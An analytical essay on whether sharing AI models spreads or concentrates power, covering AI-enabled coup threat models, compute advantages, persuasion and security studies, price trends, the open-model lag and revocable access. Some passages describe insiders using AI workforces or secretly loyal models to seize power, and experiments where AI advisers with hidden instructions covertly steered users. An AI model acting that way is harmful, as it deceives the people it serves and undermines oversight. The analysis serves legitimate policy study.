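The remaining premises concern who would control such AI. Few organisations can develop the best models, and rising costs or a government takeover could leave fewer still. If AI also does the research that improves AI, the leading project might pull far ahead. Senior people inside that project could keep the strongest systems for themselves, citing security or productivity. They could then run many copies at once to develop new weapons or take control of the military's automated systems. They would not need to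 defeat the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with small forces when the rest of the military stayed out.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three dangers: exclusive access to AI capabilities, AI workforces that obey only an institution's leader, and AI systems with secret loyalties that their developers built in. To keep any small group from having exclusive access, they recommend that developers share capabilities with several independent parties. They also want developers to disclose what their models can do and how they are using their compute. Sharing with several parties is a much narrower proposal than publishing a model for everyone, though open weights would be one way to do it.

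The argument seems strong to me as far as it concerns a capability that only one side has.

If a task requires that capability, everyone else's chance of success is zero, however much compute they have, and only sharing the capability can raise that chance.

### When one side can run far more copies

Sharing the model may not be enough, because the plotters in *AI-Enabled Coups* have a better model and also run a great many copies of it. How much the extra copies matter depends on what the plotters are trying to do.

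Suppose they plan to break into the military's computers. If the defenders have the same model, they can look for flaws first, and a flaw they repair stays closed no matter how many copies of the model attack it. In software that seldom changes, the defenders might eventually find nearly all the serious flaws, much as the Connect Four models approached perfect play. Sharing could then remove most of the danger, provided the defenders had enough compute and a head start. If the software changes every week, though, both sides must keep searching for new flaws, and the side that can search more has the advantage.

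Sharing AI tools widely does much less to stop a ruler from replacing human workers with AI. A ruler with enough chips can get a hundred thousand planners, engineers and censors by running copies of a model that anyone can download. The people whose cooperation he used to need then lose their chance to refuse, and having the same model on their laptops hardly helps them.

How a model is shared also matters. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also recommend that developers train models to refuse to help with coups. A provider that keeps the model on its own servers can maintain those refusals, at least against outsiders. Publishing the weights would make access less exclusive, but it would also let anyone try to remove the refusals by fine-tuning, and a plotter with a large cluster could then run the altered model at scale.

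The number of defenders could count in favour of distribution. Suppose a plotter has 1,000 units of compute and faces 1,000 independent defenders with one unit each, any of whom could foil the plot. Under the many-sided version of Tullock's formula, the plotter succeeds half the time at r = 1 and only 3% of the time at r = 0.5, but 99.9% of the time at r = 2. These odds are much better for the defenders than those in the two-sided table, but they assume that all the defenders join in, which is the fifth premise.

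A few well-equipped recipients may be a more dependable check. At r = 1, a rival with a thousandth of the plotter's compute would win one contest in 1,001, while a single rival with half the plotter's compute would win one in three. A court, a legislature or a competing AI company could be such a rival if it received computing capacity along with the model. Disclosing compute use also becomes more important, because a person who runs a million copies of a public model may attract no attention unless somebody outside their organisation can see what its chips are doing.

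## Which kinds of power come with the model and which grow with compute

How much an actor gains from running many copies of a model depends on the task. A simple test is to imagine two actors with the same model, one with a hundred times the other's compute, and ask how much more the one with more compute achieves. Researchers have partly measured this for persuasion and computer security, and OpenAI has published figures on its own research.

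### Persuading a willing listener

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 UK adults each talked with one of 19 language models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. They moved about 9 points towards the model's side, compared with people who had no such conversation.

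Larger models persuaded people somewhat better. Each tenfold increase in training compute added about 1.6 points to a model's persuasive effect, so a model trained with a hundred times the compute of the best models of early 2025 would score about 3.2 points higher than they did. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o differed by more than that, 3.5 points, although they were thought to be the same size. The difference came from post-training, the training a developer gives a model after it has learned from its main body of text.

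Instructions also mattered. Models told to supply plenty of facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. The facts were often wrong, and the most persuasive models and instructions tended to produce the least accurate claims. Personal information about the listener added less than one point.

Anyone who has a model can write better instructions for it, so the persuasive power gained that way comes with the model. Some of the benefit of post-training is available to them too. Hackenburg and colleagues had a small model draft at least 12 replies at each turn, and a second model chose the one most likely to change the listener's mind. This raised the effect of Llama-3.1-8B, which can run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, matching the older of the two GPT-4o versions.

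Writing 12 drafts with such a small model costs very little. However, the second model was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained on 56,283 conversations with people whose opinions they had measured. A small campaign group can download Llama in minutes but would struggle to collect those conversations. A company with a popular chatbot could collect them much more easily.

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven newer models on 19,145 people and found that the models outperformed ordinary campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. Grok 3 had also done worse than GPT-4o in the earlier experiments, even though it had the highest estimated training compute of the models tested there. Training compute alone is evidently not enough to make a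 model persuasive.

A richer actor can also hold more conversations. At Moonshot's prices for Kimi K3, a nine-minute exchange probably costs around ten cents, so a million of them would cost a campaign about $100,000. Finding a million people willing to discuss tax policy with an AI would be harder. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants, and suggest that the shortage of willing listeners may be the most important limit on AI persuasion outside experiments.

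Events since then fit that explanation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, describes an experiment by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. In the experiment, AI moved people's views about 5 points further than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. Yet Tadepalli found no evidence of comparable persuasion in the real world, even though every political campaign can use these models. Some successful influence may have gone unnoticed.

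### Steering the users of a chat service

The owner of a popular chat service already has an audience and could try to influence it secretly. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested this on 3,160 people in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group used an ordinary chatbot. A third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

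Eight weeks of covert argument shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for a single open conversation. If the three groups were about equal in size, each had roughly 1,050 people, so chance could easily produce a 1-point difference. The true effect might be zero or perhaps 3 points. Even a 1-point shift would mean a million people on a service with 100 million users, which could decide a close referendum, but the result gives little support to the fear that a provider can covertly and substantially change its users' politics.

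A provider may have much more influence over questions on which users want advice. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) summarises an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 participants consulted AI advisers about decisions such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a close friend. Advisers with hidden instructions to promote a worse option shifted preferences towards it by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones, and most participants still called them helpful.

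Experts are susceptible too. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference to analyse data with an AI agent and recommend a policy. The analysis included four choices, each with two defensible options, and a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The specialists chose the favoured option 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Only 15% mentioned the agent when they later explained their choices.

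The participants in the political experiment already held a view, whereas the shoppers and analysts were still deciding. A provider therefore probably has little covert power over opinions people already hold, but a good deal over choices they have not yet made. It can exercise that power only if it has users, and a hundred times as much compute would not provide them.

Open weights offer some protection, because a user who runs a private copy of a model avoids any hidden instructions that a chat service might add. They don't protect the user from preferences that the developer trained into the weights. Sharing a model in this way reduces somebody else's power over the user without making the user powerful.

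### Security as a contest of spending

In computer security, more compute improves the chance of success. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that success rates rise roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens an AI agent may use, so each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's illustration, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. If the trend continued, a hundredfold increase, to 200 million tokens, would raise the success rate from 5% to about 41%.

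In later tests on simulated networks, AISI found that raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, with no levelling off. Better models also got further on the same budget. With 10 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-4o from August 2024 completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps in one exercise, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8.

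For some tasks, extra compute adds almost nothing once the model is good enough. AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on its narrower security exercises, the longest of which would take a human expert 12 hours. Even on the longest tasks, both models had success rates near 100% with a budget of only 2.5 million tokens. An actor with a hundred times as many tokens could hardly do better, so extra compute is an advantage mainly on harder problems.

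These results support the claim that security is becoming a contest of spending. If an attacker's chance of finding a flaw keeps rising with the budget, the defender has to search at least as hard to find it first. AISI's runs cost about $10 each on average, with a limit of 50 million tokens, so the expense comes from searching many programs many times. AISI notes that extending a single attempt eventually stops being worthwhile, because an agent that has made a fatal error gains nothing from more tokens. A richer side therefore does better to start again with a new agent.

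The main reply is that defenders can check code before they release it. Suppose each $10 attempt has a 5% chance of finding a particular flaw. A developer who makes 100 attempts before release, for $1,000, has only a 0.6% chance of missing it. If the developer finds and repairs the flaw, an attacker who later spends a million dollars looking for it will not find it. The repair also protects every customer, including small firms that could not have paid for such a search.

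This reply is weaker for flaws that are hard to find. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, 100 attempts will miss the flaw about 90% of the time. The developer would need roughly 4,600 attempts, costing $46,000, to reduce the chance of missing it to 1%. A large software company could afford this for every major release, but a volunteer who maintains a free program could not. An attacker who made 10,000 attempts on the volunteer's program would almost certainly find the flaw.

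These calculations assume independent attempts, but copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. So an attacker using the same model as the defender will tend to miss the same flaws. If the attacker has a better model, the defender's search offers much less reassurance, which strengthens the case for giving defenders access to strong security models.

Checking code before release also doesn't protect the large amount of code already in use. Its owners have to search it for flaws while attackers do the same, and customers have to install the fixes. A small firm with the same model as an attacker can check its own website cheaply, but it relies on its suppliers to secure nearly all the other software it uses.

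### What OpenAI spends on AI labour

OpenAI's figures on its own researchers, published in November 2026 in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, show how much AI an organisation may use when it has plenty of chips. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October at list prices for outside customers, or $600,000 over 250 working days. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the heaviest users reached $23,000 a day, a rate of nearly $6 million a year each.

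OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, put the median amount at just over $600 a day in mid-August, roughly four times what it was two months earlier. This agrees with Emberson's estimate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

A university group of ten people would have to spend $6 million a year to use as much AI as ten median OpenAI researchers. It could choose a cheaper model, such as K3, but would lose some quality. OpenAI also gets the same usage for less, because it pays for the chips and electricity but not the seller's margin included in the university's price.

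OpenAI's researchers clearly value frontier agents. In a company survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to them. This shows how useful the agents seem to the people who work with them, but it is weaker evidence of how much they speed up research.

### How many AI workers the chips could run

Counting AI workers gives a rough picture of the difference in scale. Suppose each worker is an agent that writes 50 tokens, or about 37 words, per second without a break.

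The small Qwen model described earlier takes up 13.5 of the 32 gigabytes of memory on a gaming card such as Nvidia's RTX 5090. The card can read about 1.8 terabytes from its memory each second, which limits a single agent to about 130 tokens a second. Batching lets the card serve several agents at once. If each agent's conversation takes 2 gigabytes, nine agents fit in the remaining memory, and the card can produce up to 57 tokens a second for each. It could therefore run about nine agents on short jobs, but fewer on long programming tasks, which need more memory.

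A million data-centre chips is a realistic number for a company of OpenAI's size. Three methods give very different estimates of how many workers a million of Nvidia's B300 chips could run:

- If every worker had 16 chips to itself, like the sole user in vLLM's speed test of K3, a million chips would run 62,500 workers. This is a very low estimate, because no sensible company would run them that way.
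- OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. Dividing the $2,400 by those hours gives about $53 an hour for each agent, roughly what eight B300s cost to rent. On that basis, a million chips would run about 125,000 agents. The calculation combines a median cost with an average running time and uses retail prices, so it is only approximate.
- If hosts reach the 1,000 tokens a second at which a rented eight-chip server matches Moonshot's output price, a million chips could write 125 million tokens a second, enough for 2.5 million workers.

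The second and third estimates differ by a factor of 20, partly because OpenAI's agents read a lot of code and use more expensive models. Even the second implies a very large workforce, since 125,000 agents working all 168 hours of the week would put in as many hours as about 525,000 full-time workers.

The company would thus have at least several thousand times as many workers as the owner of a gaming card, and its workers would use a stronger model. A million owners of gaming cards would together have up to nine million workers, more than the company would have on any of these estimates. But those workers would be less capable and would work for a million different employers.

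### What the extra workers achieve

For work that divides into separate pieces, such as translating an archive or answering customers' questions, a hundred times the compute produces about a hundred times the output. A company with enough compute to read every contract its suppliers have ever signed may also find opportunities that a small competitor misses, even though the competitor's model understands any one contract just as well.

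Research is harder to divide among workers. If 10% of a project must be done in sequence and the rest can be shared out perfectly, a hundred times as many workers finish it about nine times as fast, or only about twice as fast if half must be done in sequence. The best outside measurement suggests a similarly limited effect so far. The Rundown AI reports that METR, a group that evaluates AI models, found Anthropic's models improving at 1.9 times their historical rate on clearly defined tasks. METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration, but it had no controlled experiment to confirm this.

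The need for judgment also limits what extra compute can do. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* reports that extra compute helps most when agents can check their own work, for instance by running the code they have written, and hardly helps when feedback is late or missing. On HealthBench, a set of medical tasks, every model stopped improving within the standard budget. OpenAI's researchers also criticised their agents' research judgment, even as the agents got better at tasks with clear results.

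AI research also needs compute for the experiments themselves. OpenAI says that compute limits progress, and that this limit may become more important as agents remove other bottlenecks. A small group with the same agents could have equally good ideas about training models but be unable to test them at a useful scale. A university mathematician is in a better position because a proof doesn't require a training run.

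Compute can be moved from one model to another, as OpenAI did in August 2026. The company restricted work on its Astra model to more secure systems after finding early evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. In the following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on Astra-class models fell by 59%, and increased work on other models offset about 85% of that decline. OpenAI temporarily lost some use of its best model, but its chips remained valuable.

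### Surveillance and administration

Some kinds of power depend mainly on having data that others lack. Suppose a million people each send and receive 100 short messages a day, or about 3,000 tokens per person. Having K3 read them all would take 3 billion tokens a day, which would cost $9,000 at Moonshot's input price of $3 per million tokens, plus the cost of the model's output.

Many companies and some criminal groups could afford that, but they don't have the messages. A messaging company may have them, unless it has encrypted them in a way it can't undo, and a government may have the legal power to demand them. Someone with a hundred times the compute could read each message more closely but wouldn't have any more messages to read. An ordinary person with the same model can't spy on the city, so sharing the model does not balance the government's power to do so.

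Legal authority works in a similar way. If a tax office uses AI to draft a million assessments, people have to pay them or appeal, but nobody would have to pay a resident who used the same model to write an equally well-reasoned demand for money.

Compute still matters to an institution that has this authority. A ministry that once had enough staff to inspect one benefit claim in a hundred could now, with enough compute, inspect all of them. A shared model helps claimants write better appeals, but they also need a right to appeal and an official or judge who will read what they send. Limits on what data the ministry may collect and which decisions it may automate would protect claimants in ways a better model could not.

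### Sorting tasks by what a small actor lacks

The second premise is that using capable models gives small actors power relative to large ones. It holds best where a good enough model lets a small actor finish a job or stop depending on someone else. It is weaker where the richer side can keep gaining from more attempts or more workers. Where power comes from users, private data or legal authority, a shared model does little to redistribute it. The table groups tasks by what a small actor with a capable model would run short of first, though many tasks belong partly to more than one group.

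| What the task mainly needs | Task | What a hundred times the compute adds |
|---|---|---|
| A good enough model | Explaining a contract or writing a shop's booking software | Little, once the result is correct |
| A good enough model | Persuading one willing listener | About 3 points of opinion if it goes into training a better model |
| A good enough model | Finding the easier flaws in a program that seldom changes | Little, after the first hundred or so attempts |
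| Volume | Finding rare flaws in software that changes often | A much better chance of finding them before the other side does |
| Volume | Translating documents or answering customers | About a hundred times the output |
| Volume | AI research | More agents and experiments, but a much smaller increase in speed |
| Users | Covertly steering people's choices through a chat service | Almost nothing without people who use the service |
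| Data | Training a system to choose persuasive replies | Little without records of how people responded |
| Data | Mass surveillance | Closer reading of the messages already collected |
| Legal authority | Collecting taxes or deciding benefit claims | More cases handled, but only for an institution with the right to decide them |

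## Whether small actors can catch up as AI gets cheaper

A hundredfold advantage in compute matters less if the same work will soon cost a hundredth as much. Testing the third premise, that small actors do not fall steadily further behind the frontier, requires separating two prices. The price of a fixed capability, such as answering science questions as well as the best models of early 2025 did, falls very fast, but the price of using the best model available at any given time has been rising.

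### The price of a fixed capability

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) finds that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. It tracks the lowest cost of reaching particular scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess over three years. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold fall.

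If a price falls by a factor of g each year, the time it takes to fall by a factor of F is

years = ln F / ln g

where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose a job costs a thousand times what a small firm can pay, so F is 1,000. If g is 13, the firm has to wait 2.7 years. If g is 5, it has to wait 4.3 years.

The formula assumes a constant g, but prices fall fastest just after a model reaches a new level of performance. Roodman and Bye found that prices fell 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that AI companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability before competition and better technology bring the price down. The first thousandfold fall may therefore take less than three years, while the next would take about four and a half at the slower rate.

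*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) found a slower decline, estimating that the price of a given level of performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. It counted all the tokens a model used to complete a benchmark, which matters because newer reasoning models often cost less per token but use many more tokens. Earlier studies that tracked only the price per token reported declines of up to 1,000-fold a year.

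The 5- to 10-fold figure covers only models that improved on earlier ones in price or score. When the researchers included every model, the decline was roughly half as fast. The rate also varied by task. For a test of software engineering, they had only 13 suitable data points, which are consistent with anything from a slight price rise to a 32-fold yearly fall.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) presents a price index built from 3,208 models and 86 providers and adjusted for each model's quality. Zhu first estimated that prices fell about twofold a year, then revised this to about 1.7-fold in a later version of the paper. The index covers the whole market, including models that a careful buyer would avoid, whereas Roodman and Bye tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score. The price of any single model changed by only about 10% a year, so buyers save mostly by switching to newer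 models. Zhu found no clear fall in the price per completed task, because reasoning models used so many more tokens.

| Yearly fall in price | Source of the figure | Wait for a tenfold fall | Wait for a thousandfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13-fold | Roodman and Bye | 11 months | 2.7 years |
| 10-fold | *The Price of Progress*, upper figure | 1 year | 3 years |
| 5-fold | *The Price of Progress*, lower figure | 1.4 years | 4.3 years |
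| 2-fold | Zhu, first version | 3.3 years | 10 years |

A small firm that can choose its model freely and has a well-defined job, such as sorting invoices, will probably see price declines near the top of the table. A firm that runs open-weight models on rented chips may see prices fall closer to fivefold a year. *The Price of Progress* estimates yearly declines of 4.6- and 4.7-fold for open models on its science and mathematics tests. Hosts of open models already have thin profit margins, so their prices fall mainly when the technology improves. Companies that sell closed models can also lower prices by cutting their margins, and some may be selling at a loss.

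### The price of the frontier

Over the same period, the cost of running the best-performing model on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year, according to *The Price of Progress*. This can happen even as the price of inference falls. If inference becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much inference, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one.

Training costs are rising too. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost of training them has grown 3.5-fold a year. Anthropic's total spending on compute and infrastructure is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's is rising threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

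If the cost of frontier performance rises by a factor of h each year, a record set a year from now will cost h times as much as today's. By the catch-up formula, a user with a fixed budget must then wait an extra ln h / ln g years to afford it. If frontier costs rise threefold a year and fixed-capability prices fall tenfold, the wait grows by about six months for each year of frontier progress. With the least favourable figures in *The Price of Progress*, an 18-fold rise and a fivefold fall, it grows by 1.8 years.

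Such a user gets better AI every year but still falls further behind. For now, this affects few people who ask a handful of questions a day, because most can afford the best models. It matters much more to a university group that wants to run hundreds of agents. The third premise seems to fail for small actors who have to buy frontier performance in bulk on a flat budget.

### How far behind open models are

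Open-weight models give small actors another way to keep up, because someone else pays for the training. From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. Epoch's previous estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

Epoch measured how far open models lag behind closed ones using its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. For each day in the period, it took the best open model then available and found the last date on which no closed model was significantly better. The lag for that day is the time since that date. The scores are uncertain, so Epoch recalculated them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher than the closed model in at least 5% of the resamples.

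That rule is generous, and if the open model must have the higher estimated score, the average lag rises to six months. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on April 20, 2026, scored 151.6, which was above OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 18, 2025 (153.5). Under the stricter rule, K2.6 was at least five months behind when it came out.

The difference in scores also suggests a longer lag. Open models trailed by 8 points on average, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The frontier advances by 14 points a year, so 8 points is about seven months of progress.

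Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the best models that fit on one gaming graphics card lag the frontier by 6 to 12 months. It calculated the largest model each card could hold at 4 bits per parameter, found the best models below that size, and compared their trend with the frontier's. The average lag was about seven months on GPQA Diamond and a little over twelve on LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. On LM Arena, though, the small models were improving faster than the frontier.

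Benchmarks may understate these lags. Developers seem to tune open models more heavily for public tests, and Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests. The longer lag on LM Arena fits this explanation, since nobody can study its questions in advance. Epoch also assumed fairly short conversations when estimating which models fit on gaming cards. A reasoning model that writes 20,000 tokens needs about 15 gigabytes of working memory, which would reduce the largest model that fits on an RTX 5090 from around 40 billion parameters to about 25 billion.

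Even so, a lag of four to seven months is short, and it has grown only slightly since 2023, although frontier spending has multiplied. It has grown much more slowly than the fixed-budget calculation would have predicted, probably because Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek do not have fixed budgets. The lag shows how far these companies are behind OpenAI and Anthropic, and small actors have the same lag only because the companies publish their models' weights.

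### Two arguments about the long run

Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), argue that cheaper AI helps both small and large developers. Better chips and algorithms let more people reach a given level of performance, which they call the access effect. The same improvements let the largest developers get more from their spending, which they call the performance effect.

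Suppose one developer has $1 billion to spend and another has $1 million. If efficiency improves tenfold, the small developer can do what used to cost $10 million, and the large one can do what used to cost $10 billion. The large developer still has a thousand times as much effective compute, so it will usually reach new capabilities first. This reasoning applies if both developers can use the improvements and extra compute continues to produce capabilities worth having.

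OpenAI recently made o3's performance 725 times cheaper with GPT-5.6 Luna, but Luna is a closed model. A small actor who buys it gains a cheap capability but still depends on OpenAI. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, argues that open models threaten the frontier companies less than they appear to, because those companies' own models are getting cheaper at every level of performance.

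Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, reach the opposite conclusion about the long run. They expect models trained on small budgets, which they call meek models, to approach the performance of the best. Their argument rests on the scaling law for a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token of a text:

loss = A × C^(−α) + L₀

C is the effective compute used in training, and L₀ is the lowest loss any model can reach. Gundlach and colleagues use 1,070 for A, 0.155 for α and 1.7 for L₀. Because α is small, each further reduction in loss takes far more compute than the last, and halving the gap between a model's loss and L₀ requires multiplying compute by nearly 90.

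Their model compares two developers who both start with a training budget of $1,000. Hardware improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms 2.8-fold, so the small developer's effective compute grows almost fourfold a year on an unchanged budget. The large developer also raises its spending 3.6-fold a year, so its effective compute grows 14-fold. With these numbers, the difference between their losses peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years. After ten years it has fallen to 0.09, even though the large developer then spends more than $300 million and the small one still spends $1,000. Both losses are approaching the same minimum, so the large developer has little room left to improve.

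The result is even more favourable to someone who only wants to run a model, because running costs fall faster than training costs. Gundlach and colleagues found some support for this in the market, where the gap on a general knowledge test between the best model overall and the best one costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had narrowed sharply. But when they compared models by size, a rough proxy for training compute, the gap appeared to be constant or growing.

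They also acknowledge a more basic limit, which is that the floor exists because the model learns to predict a fixed body of human text. Developers now train models by trial and reward and on data that other models produce, and it is unclear whether skills learned this way have a similar floor.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, shows that whether small developers catch up depends on how performance is measured. It proves that if the measure has a maximum, the gap between large and small developers eventually closes, however much faster the large developer's compute grows. If the measure has no maximum, the gap closes only when performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is extremely slow.

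They give the example of two software engineers. One checks her agent's code every few hours and wants it to be correct as often as possible. Its success rate can't exceed 100%, so a cheap model will eventually serve her almost as well as the best one. The other wants to give his agent longer and longer projects. Project length has no obvious limit, so a more expensive model may always be worth more to him.

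A cheap model can nearly match an expensive one on one measure and fall far behind on another. Suppose the cheap model gets each step of a job right 99% of the time and the expensive one 99.9%. On a benchmark of single steps, they would differ by less than one percentage point. On a 100-step job with no chance to correct mistakes, the cheap model would succeed 37% of the time and the expensive one 90%.

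Contests are a harder case for the convergence argument because a side's chance of winning depends on its opponent's compute as well as its own. The proof about measures with a maximum therefore does not cover them, even though the chance of winning cannot exceed 100%. Under Tullock's formula, if the large side's compute keeps growing faster, the small side's chance shrinks towards zero. Both arguments about the long run can therefore be right, because cheap models should become good enough for most jobs with a clear standard of success, while the largest developers keep their advantage in contests and open-ended work.

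### When a four-month lead is decisive

A four-month lead in AI models is decisive if the leader can use it to do something that others can't undo after they catch up. A law firm with that lead might win a few more cases, but a group that used it to break into the military's computers and seize power could keep that power after the next open model came out. An attacker who steals a company's trade secrets also keeps them, and a company that signs up most of the customers in a new market may keep them if switching is inconvenient.

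A lead can also protect people. If software companies get a strong security model four months before attackers do, they have four months to repair flaws.

The same lag means a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. Epoch AI's index rose by 6 points a year for models without reasoning and has risen by 14 a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so a four-month lag has grown from 2 points to nearly 5. If using AI to do AI research tripled the current pace, the same lag would be 14 points, a full year's progress at today's rate. The leader could also use its better model for that research and extend its lead before anyone caught up.

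A short lag mostly means that a seller has to keep improving. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* argues that a company will struggle to hold a market advantage with a fixed level of capability, so it must either build better models or compete on other services, such as connecting its models to customers' software. This supports the third premise in ordinary markets, but it is less reassuring about a seizure of power, where someone may need to be ahead only once.

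### Why the lag could grow

If the developers of open models all stopped publishing weights, the lag behind the frontier would grow by a month every month. The best open models in Epoch's data come mostly from a few Chinese companies, and American export rules affect those companies' access to chips. Small actors could in principle pool their resources to train a replacement, but they would have to organise first.

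These companies have needed surprisingly little compute to stay close behind the frontier. Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scores 148.2 on the index in Epoch AI's data, within 2 points of GPT-5, which came out almost six months earlier. Epoch estimates that GPT-5 took about 11 times as much training compute. At the 2.8-fold yearly rate used in *Meek Models*, better algorithms would explain only about a 1.6-fold difference over that time. Epoch labels its GPT-5 compute estimate speculative, so part of the difference may be error, and distillation could explain some of the rest.

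Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student's developer collects the teacher's answers to many questions, often with its written reasoning, and trains the student to produce similar text. This is much cheaper than finding good solutions by trial and error, because the teacher's developer has already paid for that. In January 2025 DeepSeek published a Qwen model with about 33 billion parameters that it had trained on outputs from its own, much larger R1 model. In Epoch AI's data, the distilled model scores 62% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 47% for the version Alibaba had released four months earlier.

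DeepSeek owned both the teacher model and the weights it published, but a company that wants to distil a competitor's closed model has to send it many queries through an API. The competitor can forbid this in its terms, hide the model's reasoning, or close suspicious accounts. If these measures worked well, open models would probably fall further behind, though it is hard to estimate how far because developers rarely disclose what they distilled. Distillation also works best for catching up, since a student model trained only on a teacher's answers will have trouble overtaking the teacher.

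Nobody outside a company can distil a model that the company keeps to itself. Epoch measures the lag from when a closed model becomes available, and acknowledges that the leading companies sometimes withhold their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Its data include one such model, Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician, which was unreleased in May 2026 and has no score on the index. If a company uses a new model internally for three months before selling access to it, and an open model matches it four months after that, the real lag is seven months. At the current pace of progress, the extra three months add 3.5 points to the gap on the index.

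Holding back a model loses the company sales, but it also delays competitors who would copy it. A company has a reason to wait longer if it fears distillation, or if it gains more from using the model in its own research than from selling it. The published lag could then stay at four months while the real lag doubled.

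## Access that can be withdrawn

Companies can hold back new models, and both providers and governments can take away models that people already use. The first half of the fourth premise, that nobody can cut small actors off, is therefore false for anyone who uses AI on someone else's servers. How much this matters depends on how easily access can be withdrawn and how much harm losing it would cause.

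Access is revocable if a provider, cloud owner or government can end it without the user's consent. That covers nearly everything except a model running on the user's own machine, so five questions help to tell mild cases from serious ones:

1. Who can end the access?
2. On what grounds?
3. With how much notice?
4. With what appeal?
5. What can the user fall back on?

A firm that could lose its only model overnight, without explanation, is in a much weaker position than one that would get a year's notice and has a good alternative ready, even if both pay the same price for the same model. For the second firm, losing access would only be a nuisance.

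### Living at someone else's discretion

Providers rarely cut off a customer who pays and follows the rules, but the customer still depends on them. In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that this kind of dependence limits freedom even if the more powerful party never interferes. On his account, one person dominates another if they can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, that is, without being forced to take the other's interests into account.

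Pettit's standard example is a slave with a kind master. The master never interferes, but the slave is still unfree because he can do as he likes only while the master allows it. He has to watch the master's moods and avoid giving offence. A software company that relies on an AI provider is in a far milder position, since it chose the provider and can leave. But if leaving would be expensive, the company has some reason to avoid criticising the provider or building anything that competes with it.

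Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, in essays in *Republicanism and Political Theory* (2008), object that freedom depends on how probable interference is. If the master will almost certainly never interfere, the slave has nearly all of a free person's options and is only slightly less free overall. By the same reasoning, a remote chance of losing access to an AI model is a small risk that a firm can insure against. Pettit answers that such arguments imply the slave could make himself freer by flattering his master, which seems wrong. The objection is still useful for deciding how much to spend on a backup, but Pettit's idea better explains why people might change their behaviour to avoid a cutoff that never comes.

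### The release of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and said in its launch announcement that the model was more capable than any it had made generally available. Fable had the same weights as Mythos 5, a less restricted version for approved security organisations. Separate AI systems called classifiers checked Fable's conversations for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, or distillation, and passed those requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and users saw a notice when it did.

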